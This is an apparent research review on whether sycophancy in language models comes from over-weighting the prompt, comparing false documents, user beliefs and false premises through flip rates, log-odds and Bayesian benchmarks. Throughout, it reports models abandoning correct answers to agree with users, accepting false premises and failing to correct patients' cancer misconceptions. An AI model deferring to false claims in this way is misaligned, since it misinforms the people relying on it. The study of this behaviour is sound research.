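# Context versus Learned Knowledge: Is Sycophancy in Language Models a Case of Over-Weighting the Prompt?

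## Knowledge conflicts and over-compliance: the background

When a large language model answers a factual question, it can draw on what it learned from its training text and on what is in the prompt. The two usually agree, but when they don't, models often follow the prompt even when it is wrong. Researchers have studied this under different names, depending on where the false claim appears. In studies of knowledge conflicts it is mostly in a document, in studies of sycophancy it is in a statement by the user, and in studies of false presuppositions it is in a question that takes the claim for granted.

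The capital of Poland, which most current models can state correctly, serves to show the cases side by side. A user can raise it in four ways:

- Plainly: "What is the capital of Poland?"
- After a false passage: a paragraph in the style of an encyclopedia describes London as the capital of Poland, and the same question follows.
- After a stated belief: "I believe it is London. What is the capital of Poland?"
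- With the claim built in: "Which river flows through London, the capital of Poland?"

The pairing of Poland with London comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), which used a simpler prompt than any of these. The prompt gave a one-line false statement and then the question, with no document or speaker as the source of the statement. "Warsaw" and "London" are easy to tell apart as answers, but the question about the river is harder to score because "the Thames" is true of London and doesn't correct the mistake about Poland.

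Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without help from the prompt. It is named for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Context is everything in the prompt and the conversation, including documents, results from search or other tools, the user's statements and earlier turns. A knowledge conflict occurs when something in the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Some researchers also use the term for documents that contradict each other or for a model that answers rephrased versions of one question differently, but those cases raise other problems.

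A conflict in this sense requires that the model already knows the fact, so an experiment has to check that it does. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, reran the capitals test on 31 models, added other kinds of fact, and measured recall with no false statement in the prompt. Models above about 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of capitals. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models (two older families of openly available models) recalled none of the book authors. When one of those models repeats the wrong author's name from the prompt, it has no learned answer to override, so counting the case as deference would be a mistake.

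### Over-compliance

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) group several of these behaviours as over-compliance, which they define as a tendency to satisfy requests even at the expense of truthfulness, safety or integrity. Their tests included questions with impossible premises, such as one about cats' feathers, a passage with false claims about Marie Curie, users who challenge a correct answer, and requests for help with making weapons. A model can comply with a harmful request without saying anything false, so leaving those requests out allows a narrower definition, in which over-compliance means moving further towards a claim in the context than the support for that claim justifies. This definition covers accepting false premises, sycophancy about facts, and being misled by supplied text.

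In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) count a change of answer as supported if the evidence available to the model at the time justifies it, even if the new answer is false. A model can therefore be reasonable in repeating an error from a reliable reference work, whereas adopting a user's guess without evidence is unsupported even if the guess happens to be right. They use the broader term "in-context updating" for any revision of an answer in response to information in the context, whether or not the revision is justified.

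A stated belief and a built-in premise differ only in degree. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into queries of five strengths. From weakest to strongest, these were a neutral question, a tentative belief, a question that treats the claim as settled, a request for an article supporting it, and a demand for such an article with citations. The reasoning models tested, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and were available in December 2025, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims on average across the five wordings, and 37–70% at the strongest. But the article requests also change the task, which may explain some of the rise at the stronger wordings. A model may argue for a claim because it was told to and still answer a plain question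 about it correctly.

Models also fail to challenge errors they can detect. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements taken from exam questions in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true; others asked for search terms or academic papers on the subject and mentioned the statement in passing. Most of the models objected less often when the statement was mentioned in passing, although two from the Qwen 3.5 family showed little difference. Across all the requests for search terms or papers, 65.3% of responses contained some objection, and 29.4% mixed objection with affirmation. Labeling responses only as "corrected" or "not corrected" would hide the mixed ones. The direct question also helps check that the model would otherwise have rejected the claim.

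### What counts as sycophancy

Factual sycophancy occurs when a user's apparent belief causes a model to endorse a false claim it would otherwise reject. Establishing this cause requires comparing the model's answer with the one it would have given without the user's belief, so a single transcript is not enough. In opinion tailoring, a model shifts its answers towards the user's stated identity or views on questions with no agreed correct answer. For example, it might favour higher taxes when the user is a socialist and lower taxes when the user is a conservative, and facts alone could not show either answer to be wrong.

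Excessive praise differs from both, since a model can flatter a user and still tell them that they are mistaken. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes a poem and asks for the view of a model that would otherwise judge it poor. The model keeps its judgement if it acknowledges the poem's appeal and then names its flaws. Replying "I like the poem" abandons that judgement, even though this reply is much less effusive.

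Researchers have broadened the word "sycophancy" to cover all of these behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours by whether the response concerns the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether the sycophancy is explicit or implicit. The table gives the number of papers in each category; some papers fall into several.

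| What the response concerns | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Position: verifiable claims | Contradicts a correct answer to match the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a flawed premise (11) |
| Position: opinions and values | Adopts or endorses the user's view (30) | Favours the user's view by framing, hedging or omission (16) |
| Person: traits | Praises the user's ability, character or work (12) | Conveys deference or lowers standards (1) |
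| Person: emotions | Endorses the user's feelings, warranted or not (11) | Puts comfort first through warmth or reassurance (5) |

Factual sycophancy belongs in the top row, as does the model's silence about London in the question about the river. Opinion tailoring belongs in the row below. The false encyclopedia passage doesn't fit in the table because every category refers to the user. This focus on the user follows from the review's purpose, but it also shows how a researcher could study sycophancy for years without running the comparison with a document.

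Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers covered by the review, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they agreed much less about what it is. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that runs from about 0 to 1, was .184 for single raters, so one expert's rating of a behaviour is a poor guide to another's. Ratings averaged over the whole group were very stable (.960), so there is a common ordering with wide individual variation around it. Abandoning a correct answer after the user objects was rated the most sycophantic behaviour. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while implicit behaviours towards the person, such as a deferential tone, averaged only 0.14.

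The disagreement has practical effects. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks, one of factual rebuttals and one of social validation, that rank Gemini at opposite ends. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues for a different word because models are structurally inclined to adapt to the user's framing. A sycophant, in the everyday sense, flatters insincerely for gain, and experiments on model outputs cannot observe that motive.

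In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) offer a stricter test with three conditions: the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response's reasoning or information worse. Neither warmth alone nor a change of mind on good new evidence counts as sycophancy under this test. The third condition is the most useful here because it keeps mere agreement from counting as a fault. But because the test requires a cue from the user, it cannot show whether a document making the same claim would have had the same effect, and no other definition of sycophancy can either.

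### Probabilities, log-odds and training

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or, more precisely, to word pieces called tokens). When the prompt asks only for the capital of Poland, most of the probability may fall on "Warsaw". Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network in which components called attention heads move information from earlier words to the current position. If "London" appears earlier in the prompt, attention heads can carry information about it forward and affect the answer. Contextual entrainment is the rise in a word's probability merely because it appeared in the context, even if nothing was asserted about it.

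Percentages are an awkward scale for comparing such effects, because moving from 89% to 99% takes much more evidence than moving from 50% to 60%, although both are ten-point changes. Log-odds avoid this problem. If "Warsaw" and "London" are the only two candidates, the odds of "Warsaw" are its probability divided by that of "London", and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

| Probability of "Warsaw" | Odds | Log-odds |
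|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 148 to 1 | +5 |
| 95% | 20 to 1 | +3 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | +1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 27% | 1 to 2.7 | −1 |
| 5% | 1 to 20 | −3 |

The truth margin is how strongly a model prefers the true answer to a given false one before any pressure, in log-odds. The push is how far a statement in the context moves that preference towards the false answer, also in log-odds. The preference after the statement is then simply:

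new log-odds = truth margin − push

Suppose the same statement gives two models a push of 2 (the numbers are invented). A model with a truth margin of 1 ends at −1 and is now more likely to answer "London" than "Warsaw". A model with a truth margin of 5 ends at 3 and still answers "Warsaw" about 95% of the time.

Many experiments report only the flip rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons after a statement is added to the context. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) reports flip rates of 45–88% in seven of eight models when a note credited the wrong answer to a "verified source". A flip rate can be high because the statement had a strong effect or because the model only slightly favored the correct answer beforehand. Two models may therefore have different flip rates only because one initially favored the correct answers more strongly,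 even if both respond in the same way to the person or document that contradicts them.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Most parametric knowledge comes from this stage. Some of the tendency to follow the context plausibly does too, because a document that has called London the capital of Poland will probably do so again, and a good predictor should predict the repetition. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests and suitable responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model that acts as an assistant. Preference training uses comparisons between pairs of answers, judged by people or by a model of their preferences. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

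Preference training is commonly suspected of causing sycophancy. Earlier studies reviewed by Shapira and colleagues found that people, and the models used in their place, give higher ratings to responses that affirm the user, so the training can reward agreement with a mistake. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. This figure measures expert opinion and does not show how much of the behaviour was already present in the base model.

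### Why following the context is usually right

A model's parametric knowledge stops at the end of its training data, but facts keep changing. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final (an example from Fouilhé and colleagues), so a model trained before that final needs the prompt to get the current champions right. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies such updates as a prevalent cause of knowledge conflicts. Users also correct real mistakes, ask for stories set in a Poland governed from London, and ask what would follow if the capital moved. A model that answered every such prompt with "Warsaw" would fail at much of what people want from it.

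Premises in ordinary questions are mostly true as well. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and found a false presupposition in about 13%. The sample is small, so the share could easily be several points higher or lower, and it may be higher still in medicine or law. They then compared methods for catching false premises, and those that caught more also tended to reject more true ones. Gemini 3 Flash, asked to check presuppositions about cancer without supporting documents, classified 93% of the false ones correctly but only 32.8% of the true ones. When they weighted the scores to match a 13% share of false premises, simply answering the question did best overall.

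When the prompt and memory conflict, a model can also report both instead of choosing between them. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, propose that a model should notice the conflict, identify the disputed claim and give the answer each side supports. For the false passage about Poland, that would mean reporting what the passage claims and adding that the capital is Warsaw. Every useful model must give some weight to the context, so the fault in over-compliance is giving a claim more weight than its support justifies.

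The origin of that weight is disputed. On the context-weighting account, one general process weighs context against parametric knowledge, and a user's "I believe it is London" is just another piece of context, with rather poor support. On the social-deference account, agreement with users depends on a learned tendency to seek their approval, in addition to any general use of context. The open question is whether models go wrong for the same reason when they are misled by a false passage, accept a false premise or agree with a mistaken user, and whether a tendency to please the user also contributes.

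## The context-weighting account and its rivals as testable models

Each explanation of over-compliance implies a different source for the push to comply and different conditions under which it should shrink. Experiments can test these predictions if each explanation is stated as a model of that push.

### The flip condition

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, wrote down the condition under which a model changes its answer. They paired each correct answer with a plausible false one, offered the two as lettered options, and took the difference between their log-probabilities:

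S = log P(true) − log P(false)

S0 is the value of S under a neutral prompt, which is the truth margin. A statement in the prompt changes it by ΔS, which is negative when the statement helps the false answer, so the push is −ΔS. A model that starts out right flips when the push exceeds the margin:

−ΔS > S0

By the same arithmetic, the gap in S between two models after the same statement equals the difference in their truth margins plus the difference in their ΔS. A model whose log-probabilities are more spread out will show larger shifts under any pressure. De Marez and colleagues therefore also divided each shift by the standard deviation of that model's truth margins to compare models. The condition covers only one pair of answers at a time. In free text, a model can switch from "Warsaw" to "Kraków" or give both.

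### Four contributors to the push

Up to four things could make up the push:

push = mention + evidence + user as source + user as reader

Mentioning "London" in the prompt makes the model more likely to output the word, an effect called contextual entrainment. If this were the prompt's only effect, "I am writing from London" and "London is not the capital" would both raise the probability of "London" nearly as much as "The capital is London" does.

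Evidence here means the reason a claim gives to believe it. A claim from a well-informed source is a better reason than a guess, so the part of the push that comes from evidence should grow with the apparent reliability of the source and disappear when the source is known to answer at random.

The model may also give a claim more weight when it comes from the user. In that case, "I believe it is London" moves the model's answer further than "Somebody believes it is London", even if nothing suggests that the user knows more than the other person, and even if the user will never read the reply.

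Finally, the model may lean towards the user's answer because the user will read the reply. This part of the effect should disappear if the reply goes to someone else, even though the user's belief is still in the prompt.

The context-weighting account needs only the mention and evidence terms, while the social-deference account needs at least one of the user terms. Writing the push as a sum is a simplification because the terms may interact. A user's claim might have a large effect when the prompt contains no other evidence and no effect when the prompt also contains a textbook passage. An experiment that varies one contributor therefore measures its effect only in the setting tested.

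De Marez and colleagues included five control statements that described a social setting but endorsed no answer, such as saying that the user was a professor or a child. Fewer than 1% of answers flipped under any of these, against 17–55% under the eight statements that endorsed the false option. A social setting alone therefore rarely changes an answer, but this doesn't count against social deference, because a professor who has given no opinion offers the model nothing to agree with. The eight endorsements also all named the false answer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of mentioning that answer from the effect of giving evidence for it.

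### How far a model ought to move

Of the four contributors only evidence can justify a push on a factual question, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the justified part. Suppose a model is 90% sure of "Warsaw" on a question whose only other option is "London", so that its odds are 9 to 1. A source that is right 70% of the time on such questions answers "London". It would do this 30% of the time if Warsaw were the capital and 70% of the time if London were, so the new odds are:

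9 × 0.3/0.7 = 3.86

Odds of 3.86 to 1 correspond to a probability of 79%, so the model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. If the source is right 95% of the time, the odds fall to 0.47 to 1 and the probability of "Warsaw" falls to 32%, so the model should change its answer.

| Accuracy of the source | Odds of "Warsaw" afterwards | Belief in "Warsaw" | Justified push (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
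| 50% | 9.00 | 90% | 0 |
| 70% | 3.86 | 79% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 50% | 2.20 |
| 95% | 0.47 | 32% | 2.94 |

With two options, the justified push equals the log-odds of the source's accuracy, and a model should switch when that accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Over-compliance is movement beyond the justified push. A model that dropped from 90% to 60% in response to the 70% source would still give the right answer, but it would have over-complied because it should have stopped at 79%. A model that switched in response to the 95% source would give a false answer without over-complying. A flip rate does not count the first case and counts the second as a failure.

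The number of options matters too. On a two-option question, a source that is right only 20% of the time is evidence against the option it names. On a ten-option question, if its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the same source multiplies the odds of the option it names by 2.25 relative to any other option. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a model should ignore such a source just because it is labeled "unreliable".

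### Why the standard is hard to apply

The numbers this calculation needs, including the model's own confidence, are rarely available in real conversations. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a language model's probabilities are for the next token and are not strengths of belief. A model asked for the capital of Poland may give "Warsaw" a low probability as the next word only because it is about to write "The capital is" first.

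Asking the model for its confidence also has problems. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for several related probabilities and checked whether the answers were consistent under Bayes' theorem. GPT-4o mini's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20 when they asked for a percentage directly and 0.42 when they asked how many times out of ten the model would call the claim true. Whether a model appears to have changed its confidence too much can therefore depend on how the researcher asked for its initial confidence.

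The user's reliability is usually unknown too. Nobody knows how often people who write "I believe it is London" are right, and the wording may itself carry information. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues distinguish 17 ways of expressing a belief, which differ in grammatical form, stated evidence, certainty and tone.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should give any weight to a user's certainty. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) hold in *SWAY* that a model which shifts because a user sounds certain, without offering new content, is responding to social pressure and not to evidence. Their measure keeps the facts fixed and compares how often a model takes a position when the prompt nudges it towards that position with how often it does so when nudged away. Across six models and three sets of contested questions, stronger expressions of certainty generally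 produced larger shifts. But if people who sound sure are right somewhat more often than people who sound doubtful, a Bayesian would also shift further for them. Social pressure and Bayesian updating both predict this trend, so it cannot show which is responsible. The right size of the shift depends on how well confidence tracks accuracy among the model's users.

The calculation also assumes that the model and the source make mistakes independently. If both learned from the same text, they will share errors, and in the worked example this would weaken the case for moving toward the source's answer. With independent errors, the model is right and the source wrong on 27% of questions, and the source is right and the model wrong on 7%, so after a disagreement the model should remain 79% sure of its answer. If shared errors lowered both figures by three percentage points, it should remain 86%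 sure (24 out of 28).

### What comparisons with Bayesian benchmarks found

An experiment on advice by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) closely resembles the worked example. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, they gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They measured its confidence from the probabilities of the two answer letters, after adjusting these to match its actual accuracy. They then gave Gemma advice from an invented second language model, whose answer and stated accuracy, between 50% and 100%, they could choose freely.

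When the model could not see its own first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have lowered an ideal Bayesian observer's. Agreeing advice raised its confidence only about 1.1 times as much as it should have. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the model usually gave way to opposing advice if its initial confidence was below 77% when the adviser was supposedly 50% accurate, 92% at 60% accuracy and 96% at 70%. The correct thresholds are 50%, 60% and 70%. A model that was 90% sure of its answer would therefore usually have switched when a 70% accurate adviser disagreed, even though it should have kept its answer.

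These thresholds allow a rough breakdown of the push. Advice that is right half the time gives no information on a two-option question, yet it produced a push of about 1.2 in log-odds. Raising the stated accuracy to 70% raised the push to about 3.2, when only 0.85 was justified. Part of the push was therefore independent of the adviser's stated accuracy, and the mere mention of the other answer may explain it. The rest increased with accuracy, but too steeply. The user had expressed no opinion, so deference to the user's belief cannot explain the result, although the advice appeared in the user's turn with an invitation to change the answer.

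Part of the difference between the effects of opposing and agreeing advice, which seems hard to explain with a single general weight on context, comes from measuring confidence in percentages, since a model at 90% has little room to rise. If the model in the worked example counted the 70% source's evidence twice, its confidence would fall 2.6 times as far as it should after a disagreement but rise only 1.5 times as far as it should after an agreement. Averages over many questions don't show whether the rest of the difference needs a separate explanation.

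The model's own earlier answer also acts as context. When that answer was visible, Gemma switched after opposing advice in 39% of cases, compared with 85% when it was hidden. GPT-4o also overweighted opposing advice, but both models are well behind current ones, so the sizes of these effects may be different in current models.

Atwell and colleagues added the user to the comparison. Their tasks, which had no certain answer, were to predict how a conversation would end, judge whether an action was moral, and judge whether it would be acceptable in a given country. They asked each question with no opinion, with an opinion from a named third party, and with the same opinion from the user. The table gives the average shift towards the opinion, in log-odds, for three of the six models they tested without further training.

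| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

All six models shifted further when the opinion was the user's than when it was someone else's, and the difference was statistically significant. GPT-4o mini made most of its shift even when the opinion was someone else's, whereas the small Llama model shifted only when it was the user's. The strict context-weighting account has to explain the extra shift for the user. The comparison may understate that shift because, as Atwell and colleagues note, a prompt that reports one outside opinion and no dissent may suggest that the user shares the opinion.

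They also calculated what each model should have believed by putting the model's own estimates into Bayes' theorem. Where GPT-4o mini had already moved too far on the evidence in the question, the user's opinion increased its error by about 0.10. Where it had moved too little, the opinion reduced the error by about 0.10, but only because it happened to push in the direction that the evidence already required. The average error therefore hardly changed. The benchmark accounts for the evidence in the question but gives the user's opinion no evidential value, so it cannot show how much of the movement towards the user was justified.

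*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models update their beliefs more consistently with the theorem when the prompt contains evidence. A model could do well on that test and still trust users or documents too much, because the test measures whether its probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether it correctly judges how reliable its sources are.

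### Training for approval

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that preference training rewards agreement. From such rewards, a model might learn to please whoever will read its answer, in which case it should agree less when the user cannot see the answer. Or it might learn to defer to users' stated views no matter who reads the answer. An experiment that hides the answer from the user tests only for the first possibility.

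Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a formal model of speaking to please a listener. It comes from research on human politeness, and it scores each possible remark by a weighted sum:

U = w₁ × informational + w₂ × social + w₃ × presentational

The informational term is high when the listener can work out the speaker's true opinion from the remark. The social term is high when the remark leaves the listener believing something pleasant, and the presentational term is high when it makes the speaker seem to have the intended mix of honesty and kindness. The speaker tends to choose remarks with higher scores. In the test scenarios, someone has baked a bad cake and asks how it tasted. People who want to be both honest and kind often choose an indirect remark such as "not amazing", and the weights estimated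 from such choices show how they balance these goals.

In this formal model, the speaker's opinion of the cake never changes, only what the speaker says about it. If a language model agreed about London for the same reason, its answer to the user would differ from the answer it gave elsewhere with the same prompt. Under the context-weighting account, the preference for "London" would shift regardless of who was asking. Murthy and colleagues found that instructions to be informative or kind shifted the estimated weights of language models in the expected directions. Those weights summarise a model's choices and are not evidence that it has the corresponding goals. The scenarios are about sparing someone's feelings, so they provide little evidence about false claims of fact.

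### The pragmatic account

Another explanation comes from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. When a speaker takes something for granted, listeners usually go along with it so that the conversation can continue, which linguists call accommodation. Someone who hears "My sister is picking me up" accepts that the speaker has a sister, and would seem odd if they asked for proof. Epistemic vigilance keeps people from accepting everything. Sperber and colleagues (2010) gave this name to the abilities people use to avoid being misinformed, which include judging whether a speaker is competent and honest, and whether a claim fits with what the listener already knows.

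Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, apply both ideas to language models, arguing that the models accommodate users' assumptions too readily and exercise too little vigilance. This matters when patients ask medical questions based on misconceptions. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) contains 585 such questions in the style of cancer patients, all reviewed by physicians. A system of several language models acting as doctors corrected only 2.2% of the misconceptions. The questions were selected to be difficult for models, so this figure does not estimate how often models fail to correct real patients.

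The pragmatic account predicts that models will challenge a claim less often when a question presupposes it than when someone puts it forward for discussion. *Pushback in a Haystack* found this pattern in most of the models it tested. But a model's failure to challenge a premise doesn't show that its preference has moved. A model that answers "the Thames" to the question about London may still say "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. In that case, S on the direct question hasn't changed. Accommodation can thus cause a failure to correct without any push in the sense of the flip condition, so the two need separate measurements.

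Vigilance towards a source is close to what "evidence" means in the context-weighting account. In the pragmatic account, the form of the sentence also matters, because it affects whether a model checks the claim at all.

### Sycophancy as a failure of in-context updating

Shapira and colleagues argue that explanations of factual sycophancy overemphasize approval. A user who states a belief is both a source of information and the audience for the reply. The user is only one possible source, and models also follow false claims attributed to others, especially to sources that seem reliable. The user's role as audience should matter only if models adapt their answers to the reader, and the researchers found little sign of this. They conclude that factual sycophancy arises when in-context updating, a generally useful process, gives a user's assertion more weight than its evidence warrants. They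 also report that disabling model weights chosen for their part in sycophancy weakened updating from credible sources as well.

Their thesis is looser than the strict context-weighting account because it allows for models giving the user some extra weight as a source, which they did observe when they compared the user with a neutral third party. It also covers only questions of fact. They found no consistent evidence that sycophancy on these questions shares a mechanism with excessive praise or with validation of users' moral views. They use Bayes' theorem only as an ideal for judging whether an update was warranted, and do not suppose that models calculate with it.

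The context-weighting account is partly true by definition. If in-context updating means any revision in response to information in the prompt, then a model that adopts a user's false belief has updated in context, whatever the cause. The account becomes testable with the further claim that deference to users and the use of other sources in the prompt rise and fall together and depend on the same internal parts.

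The context-weighting account is also compatible with one version of the approval explanation. Preference training could have increased the weight that models give to users' claims within a general process for using context. Approval would then explain where the added weight came from, and in-context updating would explain how it operates now. Results about speakers and readers provide evidence about the current process, while comparisons between base models and their trained versions provide evidence about the origin of the added weight.

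The table sets out what each explanation predicts and what would count against it.

| Explanation | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Context weighting, from mention and evidence alone | Equally well-supported claims push equally hard, whoever makes them | A user's claim pushes harder than a matched claim from someone else |
| Seeking the reader's approval | Agreement falls when the user cannot see the reply | Agreement is the same whoever reads the reply |
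| A trained habit of deferring to users | Preference training adds a push specific to users' claims | Base models already show the same extra push for users |
| Accommodation with too little vigilance | Models challenge presupposed claims less often than asserted ones | The form of the claim makes no difference |
| Failed in-context updating | Deference to users and use of other sources change together and share internal parts | A small, targeted change removes one and leaves the other intact |

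The first row depends on what counts as a matched claim. A user who asks about their own symptoms, employer or home town may know more than a stranger does, so a model could reasonably give the user's claim more weight as evidence. Stating the same accuracy for both speakers, on a question where neither has inside knowledge, removes most of this ambiguity.

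## Experiments with false documents and statements

A false passage about Poland contains no opinion from the user, so of the four possible contributors to the push, only the mention of "London" and the evidence for it can be at work. The context-weighting account would fail if models kept their learned answers whenever a document contradicted them and changed them only for people. In the first experiments of this kind, models did keep their learned answers.

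### Entity substitution

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, set out the method that much later work builds on. They took a question with a passage that answers it and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, so that every "Warsaw" in a text about Poland's capital might become "London". They then counted how often a model gave each answer:

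memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

A model that gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 60 times and something else 20 times has a ratio of 20/80, or 25%.

Longpre and colleagues concluded that models relied too much on memorised information, but the effect varied and was large for numbers and dates. When they replaced a number with a piece of text, so that the passage no longer offered a sensible answer, the model kept the original number at least 83% of the time. This rate was also high for questions like those in the model's training set, and low for questions whose answers did not occur there. The model had been trained on this task, so in some cases it was probably recalling answers from that training.

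Later studies using the same kind of edit found that models followed the passage more often. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) gave a model several retrieved passages and altered all of them, and the memorisation ratio fell to 2–15%. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to answer from a passage. It gave the passage's answer 79% of the time with the original text and 67% after a substitution. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that a model that never knew the original answer will also score near zero, so low ratios need careful interpretation too.

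Substitution changes a name in a document but leaves the surrounding text intact. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the edited text makes London the capital of the USA and, in the same sentence, the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." An edit like this makes the false document less persuasive, because the sentence reads like a mistake and the remaining clues favour the original answer. The method may therefore understate how readily models follow a coherent false document.

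### Coherent counter-evidence

To test this, Xie and colleagues had a language model write the opposing passages from scratch. They worked with eight models from 2022 and 2023, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so their rates are now of historical interest. Most of the questions came from PopQA, a collection of about 14,000 questions on people, places and works. The rest were true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. The procedure had four steps:

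1. They asked each model a question with no passage and had it write down its answer with supporting background. They dropped the questions it declined to answer.
2. They chose a conflicting answer of the same type and told ChatGPT to write a realistic passage in support of it, inventing evidence where necessary.
3. A separate model checked that each passage really supported its answer.
4. They showed each model its own background text and asked again. On PopQA the answer changed in 2–17% of cases, depending on the model, and they removed those cases as too unsteady to count as knowledge.

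In the main test, a model read one or more passages and chose its own earlier answer, the opposing answer or "uncertain". The table gives the memorisation ratios on PopQA for three of the models, as percentages.

| Model | Two opposing passages | One supporting, two opposing | One of each | Two supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 99.8 |
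| Llama 2 70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 96.0 |

When given only passages that contradicted its own answer, GPT-4 abandoned that answer about 91% of the time, and the other two models did so about 97% of the time. One invented passage named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the French government's website. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer and attributed 34 of them to ambiguous passages, claims that defy common sense (such as black snow) or questions that give the answer away.

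These high rates mix successful misinformation with useful correction, because Xie and colleagues also kept questions that the models had first answered wrongly. GPT-4 got 49% of PopQA wrong without a passage, and in those cases the opposing passage supported the true answer. The study doesn't separate the two kinds of case, so its rates do not measure over-compliance.

When the models saw one passage supporting their answer and one opposing it, they kept their own answers much more often, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. In terms of log-odds, two equally strong passages may simply cancel out, leaving the model's starting preference. A model with a firm answer should then nearly always keep it, but ChatGPT did so only 43% of the time. If anything, the opposing passage had more effect than the supporting one. GPT-4 kept about 80% of its answers on the most popular subjects,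 which is what we would expect if its starting preference was strongest there.

Some of the changes in the models' answers had nothing to do with the quality of the evidence. Llama 2 7B kept its own answer in 33% of cases when the passage supporting it came first and in 83% when that passage came second. Detail also mattered for the opposing answer, which ChatGPT chose 57% of the time when both sides had full passages but only 19% when the opposing side was cut to a bare answer. Cutting the supporting side to a bare answer instead made almost no difference.

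### From one sentence to a passage in 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues have since compared the two kinds of false context directly, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. The weaker kind was a single sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London". The stronger was a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim. The passage raised the share of false answers in all 31 models, by between 1 and 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

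| Model | False answers after one sentence | After a coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 94% | 95% |
| Pythia 12B | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 48% | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B, base model | 39% | 97% |
| Ministral-3 14B, instruction-tuned | 44% | 75% |

GPT-2's rate could not change much, and it includes facts the model never learned. The larger Qwen models are more informative because they resisted the single sentence more than half the time but hardly ever resisted the passage. Across all 31 models, the rate of following the false text ranged from 39% to 94% for the sentence and from 71% to 97% for the passage. Resistance to a one-line falsehood therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will respond to a well-written document.

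A passage also differs from a sentence in ways unrelated to evidence, and Fouilhé and colleagues tested several of them separately. Stating the false capital twice instead of once brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% false answers, although repeating a sentence gives no further reason to believe it. Length alone had no consistent effect. Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of false answers in Pythia 2.8B from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by 28 percentage points in Qwen3 4B and by 39 in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. When the plant-cell text came before the false statement, Pythia 2.8B gave the false answer only 41% of the time, which would be unexpected if models simply favoured whatever they read last.

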